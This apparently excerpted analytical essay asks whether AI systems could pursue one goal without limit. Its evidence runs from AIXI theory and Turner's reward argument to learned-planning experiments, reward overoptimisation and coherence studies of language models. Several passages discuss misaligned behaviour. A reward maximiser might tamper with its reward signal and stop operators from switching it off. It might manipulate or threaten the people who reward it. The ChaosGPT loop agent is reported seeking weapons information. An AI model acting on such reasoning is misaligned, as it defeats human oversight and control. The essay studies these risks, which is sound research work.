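| Goal about the world | No, only the order of stored values | No, only positions in the game | Yes, if it adopts the user's request about real files |
| Model that includes the machine | No | No, apart from the time on the clock | Partly, from training text and the results of commands |
| Search over actions | No, it follows fixed steps | Yes, over legal moves | Sometimes, in written reasoning; less clear inside the network |
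| No stopping point | Stops when the list is in order | Stops searching at its time limit, and the game ends | Normally stops when the task is done or the budget runs out |
| Persistence | Only while it runs | The code fixes the objective | While the request stays in its input or notes |

The agent comes closest to meeting the requirements, but most of its entries are uncertain because nobody wrote the language model's behaviour line by line. Finding out what it pursues, and whether it plans, means studying what training produced, whereas a programmer can read the code of the sorting routine and most parts of a conventional chess engine.

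### Does a model pursue its reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's actions and adjusts the model to score better. The score is called reward, and textbooks often describe the model as an agent that tries to maximise it. If this were literally true, every such model would have a goal that is very hard to satisfy, because there is usually more reward to get.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this misunderstands what reward does. A simple training rule of the kind he had in mind, known as a policy gradient method, is

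Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to action a in situation s. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations. The reward appears only in this rule, which the training software applies from outside the network. When the trained network runs, it turns a situation into probabilities for actions, and that calculation need not include R.

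Suppose somebody trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no automatic reason to seize it, because training has never reinforced thoughts about the button. Turner thought that a clever robot might even avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button and leave the rubbish where it was.

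Training that selects for high reward need not produce a system that wants reward, because it selects equally for whatever always goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in its surroundings, training selects for reaching red things just as strongly as for getting reward.

Turner limited his claim to some methods. He meant model-free policy gradient methods, in which the network does not plan with a model of its surroundings. Other methods do calculate with predicted reward. In value iteration, for instance, a table stores an estimate V of the reward obtainable from each state s, and the program repeatedly updates it:

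V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. A large reward far away raises the estimates of all the states that lead to it, and the agent then heads for that reward. AIXI also maximises reward by definition. Turner thought that results about such methods had little bearing on real agents, because the guarantees depend on conditions such as trying every action, which would soon destroy a robot. Others were not persuaded, and the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

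Language models are a difficult case for Turner's original argument. He admitted in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning begins with a model that has already learned from text. He has since accepted that such a model has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so the training could reinforce thoughts about reward. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he used to, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

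Even if Turner is right, his argument is about what a trained system pursues, not how far it goes in pursuing it. His robot might learn to put away rubbish up to a point, or without limit. A robot that refuses to press the button to protect its interest in rubbish already has a model that includes itself and a goal it defends.

### Optimisers that arise in training

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between being optimised for a purpose and optimising for something. Training or design fits every AI system to a purpose, but the system need not optimise for anything itself. An image classifier, for example, is trained until it makes few mistakes, but it only turns a picture into a label and does not search for ways to reduce its mistakes.

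Training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser. The glossary to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* calls this network a mesa-optimiser and the training process the base optimiser. Their goals are the mesa-objective and the base objective, respectively. A network trained to leave mazes by a green door might search for routes to anything green. It would do well in every training maze but go wrong in a maze with a green plant.

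In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explained that a system is an optimiser if it internally does some sort of search according to some objective. Richard Ngo has objected that it isn't obvious what "internal search" would mean for a neural network. A network multiplies and adds numbers in one layer after another, with no line of code that lists candidate plans, so a search would have to be a pattern in that arithmetic. Researchers have looked for such patterns in several networks.

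### Plans inside game-playing networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network processes a position once and gives a probability to each legal move, so any look-ahead must happen inside it. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

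Leela's network has a separate internal representation for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues altered a position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, and copied the network's activity for one square from the altered position into the original run. If this made the correct move much less likely, the activity on that square mattered. The square where the player's piece would land after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers lowered the probability of the correct first move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the other squares, the equivalent fall was from 50% to 37% on average.

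They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read this later move from the network's activity, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe on a network with random weights predicted where the later move would land only 15% of the time, so the 92% can't be due to the probe alone. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the chance of the right move from, for example, 50% to below 18%.

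This is good evidence of looking ahead, but not of search in Hubinger's sense, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network does consider several sequences of moves, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

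In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these winning lines ended in checkmate. The earlier tests from Jenner and colleagues showed the look-ahead working much as usual in these positions, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

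A network can contain a working look-ahead search that does not determine the network's actions. Anyone who found a search inside an AI system would still need to show that its results control what the system does. A system that usually prefers safe moves also calls for caution, because it may already have found the dangerous ones.

The clearest case of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning on 8 by 8 boards with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning program.

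Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network's activity the direction from which the player would next step onto each square, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network began with a route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the experimenters made the player stand still for the first five turns, the plans improved during those turns.

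They then changed the plans to see whether the network's behaviour would change too. They built 200 levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally took the shorter option. They added patterns learned by the probes to the network's activity, marking the short option as unused and the first step of the long one as planned. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long path and solved the level in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For the box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

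These interventions make it hard to explain the plans as a by-product of the player's behaviour. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it rests largely on examples in which the route changed. Still, without being programmed to, the network predicts the effects of its actions and revises its plans, and by that standard it meets the requirement for search. It fails the other requirements about as clearly as a conventional chess engine does, because its plans concern boxes on a grid and there is nothing left to plan once the fourth box is on its target.

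### Plans inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may still prepare for a word that comes later. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls this planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model to write it. The same representation must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity isn't enough, because one could also predict the output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and that program doesn't plan.

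Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of five sizes with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Hanna and Ameisen then used auxiliary networks to break the models' activity into features that mostly stand for one concept each. They found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. Strengthening them fivefold in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

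Preparing one word ahead is a modest achievement, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested rhyming couplets. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before writing the line that led up to it. The largest Qwen model in the test rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen altered its activity at the end of the first line to favour another rhyme, it switched to that rhyme in about 40% of cases. But it did little to prepare for the new rhyme, since the words leading up to it suited it no better than the original words did.

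Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of models on the same kind of task. In the largest models of all three families, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break before the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in the others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, because those models kept using information from the rhyming word in the first line. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is much larger than that uncertainty.

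*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that in two language models, the internal signs of a future token weakened drastically as the token got further ahead. Together, these experiments suggest that some openly available language models prepare for words a short way ahead, and that larger models do this better. None of the experiments found anything like a hidden plan for acting on the world.

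These experiments do not rule out planning by language-model agents. The models tested are much smaller than the strongest systems of 2026, and writing a rhyme requires little planning ahead. More importantly, an agent can plan outside its network by writing out several options, comparing them, choosing one and saving it in a file. The text then serves the same purpose as the Sokoban player's activations. People can read such a plan, although the written reasoning may not reflect everything that affected the choice.

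Training may also increase a model's internal planning. In ordinary training on text, a model that fails to plan for "accountant" is still given the correct "an" and continues from there. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models face more pressure to plan when they learn from their own outputs by reinforcement learning, because they then have to continue from the words they produced earlier.

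## Can a system that pursues one goal without limit be built?

None of the systems in the previous section meets all five requirements for pursuing a goal without limit, but that doesn't show that such a system can't be built. It would be impossible in principle if the idea contradicted itself or the laws of physics. It might also be possible in principle but beyond what people can build with real computers and training methods. An argument that settles one of these questions may not settle the other.

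### The ideal maximiser

An exact description of such a machine has existed since 2000. AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, acts to maximise its total reward, a number that arrives with each observation. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a formula for its next action. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI chooses the action aₖ that maximises

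Σ_{xₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{xₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{xₘ} [ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) ]

Here k is the present step and m is the last step. Each x is what AIXI might observe after an action, and each r is the reward that comes with it. Each q is a program that would have produced everything AIXI has observed so far and would go on to produce the future under consideration. Each program is a possible explanation of the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every additional bit halves the program's weight. The formula multiplies the total reward in each possible future by the weight of the programs that predict it. The sums average over what the world might do, and the maxima represent AIXI taking its best action at every later step.

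Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has observed, and it has one step left. One program is 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter one gets four times the weight, and their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and nothing for the right. The longer one predicts 5 for the right lever and nothing for the left. The expected reward is 0.8 for pulling left and 1 for pulling right, so AIXI pulls the right lever, even though it assigns an 80% probability to getting nothing.

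AIXI never reaches a point before step m at which it has collected enough reward, so it is a fanatical optimiser with reward as its goal. Its existence on paper shows that a limitless maximiser is not a self-contradictory idea, but some versions of the idea fail. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions, and requires them to be continuous so that a best policy exists. Suppose, for example, that a button pays out only once, and pays 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Pressing at step 10 pays 0.9 and pressing at step 100 pays 0.99. Waiting one more step always pays more, but an agent that waits for ever gets nothing. No policy is best, so no agent can maximise the payment.

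Even a well-defined maximiser may do badly. Hutter describes an agent whose first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The agent has no way to tell which action leads where, and for any action it picks, there is a possible world in which that action leads to hell. AIXI gets the highest *expected* reward, averaged over all computable worlds and weighted towards simpler ones, but we can infer little from this about how it would do in our world.

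No computer can run AIXI, because adding up its weights would require knowing which programs ever produce the right output, and no general method can determine that. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each of them t units of time per step. Each decision takes time proportional to t × 2ˡ. A hundred bits is enough for only about twelve characters of text, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of that length. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would take 40,000 years to make each decision. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a much rougher approximation, which learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, say that practical, scalable algorithms derived from this theory remain elusive.

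This rules out a perfect maximiser, but not necessarily an imperfect one. The chess program Stockfish beats every human, even though no realistic computer can compute perfect play.

### A player outside the game

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world. It considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers contains an AIXI. It therefore assumes that nothing in the world can overwrite its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI could not correctly represent a world containing a second AIXI either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) covers the general problem of agents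 that are part of the world they reason about.

A machine built on this plan might drop an anvil on its own computer to find out what happens. Hutter points out that a robot would learn from experience to take some care of itself, because it earns less reward when it malfunctions. But a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stop for good, which leaves it little time to learn this. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, just as animals have reflexes.

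*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, treats death as a state in which the agent receives zero reward forever. The agent avoids death if the rewards in life are positive and seeks it if they are negative. Adding the same constant to every reward in life can therefore turn a suicidal agent into one that preserves itself above all else. Engineers usually regard such a constant as harmless, so they could make either kind of agent unintentionally.

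Researchers have proposed several repairs. One uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about machines that can use the oracle themselves. This lets an agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but note that it still assumes unlimited computing power. They also studied the most direct repair, in which the agent explains its own actions with the same rules it uses to explain its observations. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, this agent can fail to learn even a world that simply repeats each action back to it. A standard adjustment to the probabilities solves the problem for worlds without randomness. Nobody knows whether an agent that chose its own actions would ever fail this way.

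Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory addresses the agent's place in the world and the presence of other agents like it. The blind spot therefore looks like a defect in the original formula rather than a barrier to building maximisers. A language model that has read about data centres can predict the damage an anvil would do to one without a new theory of probability.

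### Seizing the reward

A reward maximiser might take control of its reward signal instead of doing what its makers wanted to encourage. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. Hutter thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. If there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might tamper with the signal directly, but he expected it not to, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. He compared this to people avoiding hard drugs because of the later consequences.

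Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau were less optimistic in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before receiving them. They argued that agents seeking reward, a particular observation, or accurate predictions would all use the box. The reward-seeking agent would then care only about surviving. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because false observations teach it nothing about the world.

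Hutter's comparison with drugs seems weak. Drugs damage the body a person needs to enjoy later rewards, but a machine that fixes its reward at the maximum loses nothing as long as it keeps running. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and tampering earns 1, with a million steps left. Tampering is the better choice if it has more than a 60% chance of lasting. Once the machine has tampered, even a 1% chance that somebody will immediately switch it off reduces its expected reward by 10,000 units, so it has a strong reason to stop its operators from doing so.

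Participants in online discussions have questioned this last step. One suggested that a very capable machine would also tamper with the clock that counts its steps, after which running for a second or ten billion years would make no difference to its goal. Another pointed out that if every plan leads to the same infinite reward, the machine has no reason to choose one plan over another, even one that protects it. The outcome would depend on how the machine plans and where its designers put the reward calculation.

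Wireheading is therefore an obstacle to building a paperclip maximiser by rewarding a machine for paperclips. It does little to prevent someone from building a machine that pursues something without limit, because the machine could pursue its own reward signal that way.

### Asking for diamonds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers worried about AI devised the diamond-maximiser problem, which removes most of the usual difficulties. An imaginary programmer has unlimited computing power and can ignore all questions of human values. The programmer only has to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The problem has no generally accepted solution.

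AIXI shows why it is hard to give a system a goal about physical things, such as making diamonds. It represents each possible world as a program that outputs observations, and no part of the program is labelled "carbon". Two programs could predict the same camera images even if one simulates atoms and the other simulates quantum fields. A programmer could reward images of diamonds instead, but the machine could then earn the reward by holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera. The more general utility functions in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* have the same problem, because they still score histories of actions and observations.

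A programmer might define diamond in terms of a particular theory of matter, but the machine may later discover a better one. If the definition treats atoms as indivisible balls, it won't apply to anything once the machine learns that atoms have nuclei. The programmer would also have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts. Peter de Blanc called this sort of breakdown an ontological crisis in 2011. People usually get through such crises without noticing, and they still wanted diamond rings after physicists discovered neutrons, but we don't know how to write down what people do.

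Another approach is to train a system until it seeks diamonds, without defining them. Alex Turner outlined how this might work in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). He aimed for a system that reliably makes diamonds and also cares about other things, rather than a pure maximiser, which he considered an unnatural kind of mind. His outline makes the problem easier partly by no longer requiring the system to pursue diamonds without limit.

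But training can go wrong, as it did in the invented maze with a green door. Something similar happened in a real experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin throughout training. Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

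Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The 2% result is encouraging, but the experimenters already knew which two goals to separate. A designer who wanted a system to pursue diamonds would have to anticipate every convincing substitute for them.

The failures with diamonds and coins concern the choice of a goal. They make it unlikely that anyone could produce a machine devoted to exactly what they specified, but they don't rule out that training could produce one devoted to something else. The CoinRun agent gives no evidence of limitless pursuit, since it stopped at the wall.

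### Any goal with any intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Defenders of the paperclip scenario need something like it, since they assume that a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips. In 2015, commenters on the LessWrong article *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* debated the thesis. The article describes the brain as a general learner, which begins with a rough prior over models of the world, a learning algorithm and an initial utility function. Infants, for example, begin with basic taste detectors and a very simple sense of which tastes are good, and experience builds on this.

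One commenter suggested that the thesis may be true of all possible minds but false in practice. A learner of this kind starts with no concept of a paperclip, so its makers may have no feasible way to program it to "maximise paperclips". The article's author agreed that nobody could simply write in such a goal, and said engineers would have to provide a rough initial utility function and then train the machine in just the right way. But evolution produced humans who roughly follow the goal "be fruitful and multiply", so the author thought engineers could probably produce a machine that multiplied paperclips.

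The author thought it unlikely that anyone would do this by accident, because wanting paperclips is a fairly complicated goal. The author saw more danger in goals that are simple to specify, such as gaining as much knowledge as possible or keeping as many future options open as possible. Neither goal refers to people or has an obvious stopping point, and the author expected a powerful machine with either one to behave like a sociopath.

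Researchers have since given learning systems goals of this type, with less extreme results. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents by rewarding them for seeing things they had failed to predict. They then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent could never learn to predict the picture, and the television greatly slowed its progress through the maze. The experiment supports the author's claim that curiosity is easy to specify. It also shows that a system may satisfy a simple goal in an easy but useless way, although a more capable system might avoid this particular distraction.

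*orthogonality is expensive* summarises an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that separating a system's goals from its intelligence takes a lot of resources. A system that could pursue any goal equally well would need too many resources to be practical, so real designs give up some of this flexibility for efficiency. A chess network, for example, learns a great deal about which positions lead to a win, and most of that knowledge would be of little use if somebody asked it to lose all its pieces as quickly as possible.

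This is a good reason to doubt that engineers will build a general intelligence that can be given any goal they like. But a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to be good at pursuing other final goals. If specialising reduces the resources a system needs, a machine with one permanent goal might even need fewer than a flexible one.

Another participant in the 2015 exchange asked who would want such a machine. This participant argued that people want software that does particular jobs, and that they deal with dangerous cars by setting speed limits instead of trying to make the fastest possible car safe. An opponent pointed to financial trading, where programs decide in fractions of a second and a firm that waited for human approval would lose to its rivals. The participant replied that trading software still has off switches. It does, but it also matters whether the owners would use them if doing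 so costs money.

### Knowing and caring

Some critics argue that a maximiser would see for itself that its goal was absurd. In the 2015 exchange, the commenter who doubted the thesis in practice imagined a speaker who had made 100 billion statements to a machine, nearly all of them verifiably true. The commenter argued that if the speaker then said that stopping paperclip production would be good for the machine, the machine would believe this and stop. The commenter conceded that the machine might answer that only paperclips are good for it.

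Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that doomsday machines are incoherent. He considers a machine whose goal is human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, and its programmers protest. The machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. It still acts as though its conclusion could not be mistaken. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a superintelligent machine to resolve the contradiction by redesigning itself to consider as much context as possible, as human minds do.

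In a later discussion he gave the example of a gardening AI that has to pick strawberries and concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The machine knows that this will deliver smears of charcoal to the kitchen, and it can hear the people there objecting. He thought it ludicrous to call a machine superintelligent if it went ahead anyway.

Rob Bensinger, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. He agreed that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did. But it could understand their wishes without having a utility function that gives those wishes any weight. Programmers could try to solve this by telling the machine to do what they mean, but somebody would have to write that instruction correctly into the first, less intelligent version. They can't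 ask the finished superintelligence for help, because its goal is already in place by then. Humans also know about goals they don't adopt, since people who learn what natural selection favoured do not usually stop using contraception.

The strawberry example is persuasive because the flamethrower fails by the machine's own standard. The machine's goal is to get strawberries, and the flamethrower burns them to charcoal, so a capable planner would reject that plan whatever people thought of it. The dopamine drip may be different, because it would score highly if the utility function measures happiness by brain chemistry. In that case, people's protests would show only that they dislike the drip.

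Knowing that it could be wrong would not necessarily stop such a machine either. Suppose it scores the drip at 1,000 and ordinary kindness at 100. The protests convince it that there is a 50% chance of a serious mistake in its calculations, which would make the drip worth 0. The drip's expected score is still 500, higher than that of kindness. Doubt lowers the expected scores of drastic plans, but the machine still compares them by the same measure. To change its mind for Loosemore's reason, it would also have to be uncertain whether that measure was the right one, and its designers would have to give it that uncertainty.

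Loosemore's case is stronger when he predicts what people will build. He attacked a design that reasons by explicit logic and maximises an explicit utility function, and he pointed out that nobody had come close to general intelligence that way. Language models, the most general systems people have built since, work through vast numbers of small learned influences, and no line of their code states a utility function. This makes the design he attacked less relevant, but it doesn't show that a machine of that design would repair itself.

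### Are unconstrained optimisers useless?

Barak guessed that unconstrained maximisers would be of little use well before they became dangerous. The training of language models provides a partial test, because developers have often limited how far a model can go in pursuit of reward. They begin with a model that has learned from text, and train it to produce outputs that score well. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

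objective = average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing output y, and π(y) is the trained model's. Both averages are over the trained model's outputs. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the trained model differs from the starting model. The number β sets the size of the penalty for this difference.

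At the best policy, r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output y, where r(y) is the reward. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is thus proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β).

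Suppose one output has a starting probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. If β is 0.5, the exponential is about 7.4, and the output's probability rises to about 7%. If β is 0.1, the exponential is about 22,000, and the probability rises to 99.6%. As β approaches 0, the model becomes a maximiser that always chooses the output with the highest reward. If the output's starting probability were one in a billion, it would still be very rare at a β of 0.1, but its probability would be almost 99% at a β of 0.04. A large enough reward can always overcome the penalty unless the starting probability is exactly zero.

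In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a model moves further from its starting point. Developers often use a reward model, a network that learns to predict, imperfectly, which outputs people prefer. Having people judge outputs at every stage would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against the proxies.

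The proxy score kept rising, but the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and chose the one with the best proxy score, the large model's score followed the curve

score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the score reaches its peak of 2.5 at d = 5, and at d = 10 all the improvement has gone. Larger proxies gave better results and allowed more optimisation before the decline. Adding the KL penalty during reinforcement learning did not improve the true score that a model could reach at a given distance. It worked much like stopping the training early.

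Later work has found similar limits. Hadi Khalaf and colleagues reported in 2025 that several methods of selecting among a model's answers show the same rise and fall. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. For example, an output might have a starting probability of one in a million and wrongly receive a reward of a million. Raising its probability to one in a thousand increases the average reward from 1 to 1,000. This gain is worthless, yet the trained model stays very close to its starting point. The KL divergence is only 0.006, compared with 0.077 for the change from 1% to 7% above.

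Barak therefore seems right about systems that optimise an unreliable score, but some scores are much more reliable. A chess engine doesn't become worse at winning when it searches harder, because the rules of chess define a win exactly. In 2025 developers began training models without the penalty on mathematical problems whose final answers a program can check. ByteDance's DAPO and Mistral's Magistral both did this and produced useful models, though they still limited the size of each training update. Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the starting model even without a penalty, because it learns from outputs that the model already produces.

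Removing the penalty did not make these models maximise a goal without limit. The penalty restrains how unusual a model's outputs are, not what effects they have. A command that deletes a company's files may be very ordinary text. A system can also fail by its developers' standard and still be harmful. A machine that optimised the wrong measure very competently would be useless to its owners but could still be difficult to stop.

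### A loop around a capable model

All of these obstacles apply to deriving a maximiser from a formula or training one. Someone could instead take a capable model that has no limitless goal and put a simple program around it. The program prompts the model for the action that would lead to the most paperclips, carries out that action, gives the model the result and repeats the process. This loop uses the model's knowledge of the world to pursue a fixed goal, and it doesn't stop at any number of paperclips. The builder doesn't have to define a paperclip, because the model can already interpret the word.

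Genewein and colleagues give this idea some theoretical support. AIXI combines a universal predictor with a planner, and they note that training on enormous amounts of text may produce a rough, limited version of the predictor. Following the AIXI recipe would then mean adding explicit planning and decision-making around it. They consider it an open question how far today's agent software meets this ideal.

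People have already tried to build a crude version. In 2023 an anonymous user ran ChaosGPT, a version of a program that called GPT-4 in a loop, and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the internet for powerful weapons, found information about the largest nuclear bomb ever tested and posted threatening messages on Twitter. The user didn't need to solve the diamond problem to give ChaosGPT that goal, and the program had no realistic way to achieve it.

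Such a loop pursues its goal only as far as the model's answers direct it to. If the model has learned to give the advice a sensible person might give, it may recommend opening a second factory and then stopping, or it may refuse to help. A more determined builder could have the program request a thousand plans, ask the model to estimate how many paperclips each would produce, and carry out the plan with the highest estimate. This program would be a rough expected utility maximiser, whether or not the model wants anything.

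The selection would also favour plans that the model overrates. If a thousand plans are equally good and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10 paperclips, the highest estimate will be about 32 too high on average. With poor estimates, the program would waste its resources on plans that only look good, much as Gao's models did. A better model would reduce these mistakes without any change to the loop.

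## Do current AI systems behave like single-goal maximisers?

Since 2025, researchers have tested how steadily language models pursue a goal, using quiz questions, coding tasks, toy blocks and simulated offices. The results are easy to misread because different kinds of failure can look alike. A system that does something alarming may be pursuing a goal without limit, or it may be pursuing an ordinary task further than its users would accept, like a student who cheats in an exam. It may also be confused and do something different on the next attempt.

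### Consistent and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times to try to distinguish confusion from pursuit of the wrong goal. The work came out of a research fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One co-author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had already hypothesised that more intelligent entities are less coherent, an idea that appealed to Barak in 2023.

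They reasoned that a model in pursuit of the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a confused model should go wrong in different ways. Their measure divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far the individual answers spread around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4. A model that answers 8 or 12 equally often is right on average, so its bias is 0, but each answer is 2 away from the average, which gives a variance of 4. The two models have the same error, and what distinguishes them is the share that comes from variance:

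incoherence = variance ÷ error

The first model has an incoherence of 0 and the second an incoherence of 1. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all current reasoning models in summer 2025. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each task about 30 times or more.

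The clearest result is that incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting when the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Questions that prompt longer reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question that were above and below the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample, although the researchers chose that example because it was one of the most variable.

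The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on questions of every difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also cite as evidence a small survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked the same list by coherence. Entities ranked near the top for intelligence tended to be near the bottom for coherence.

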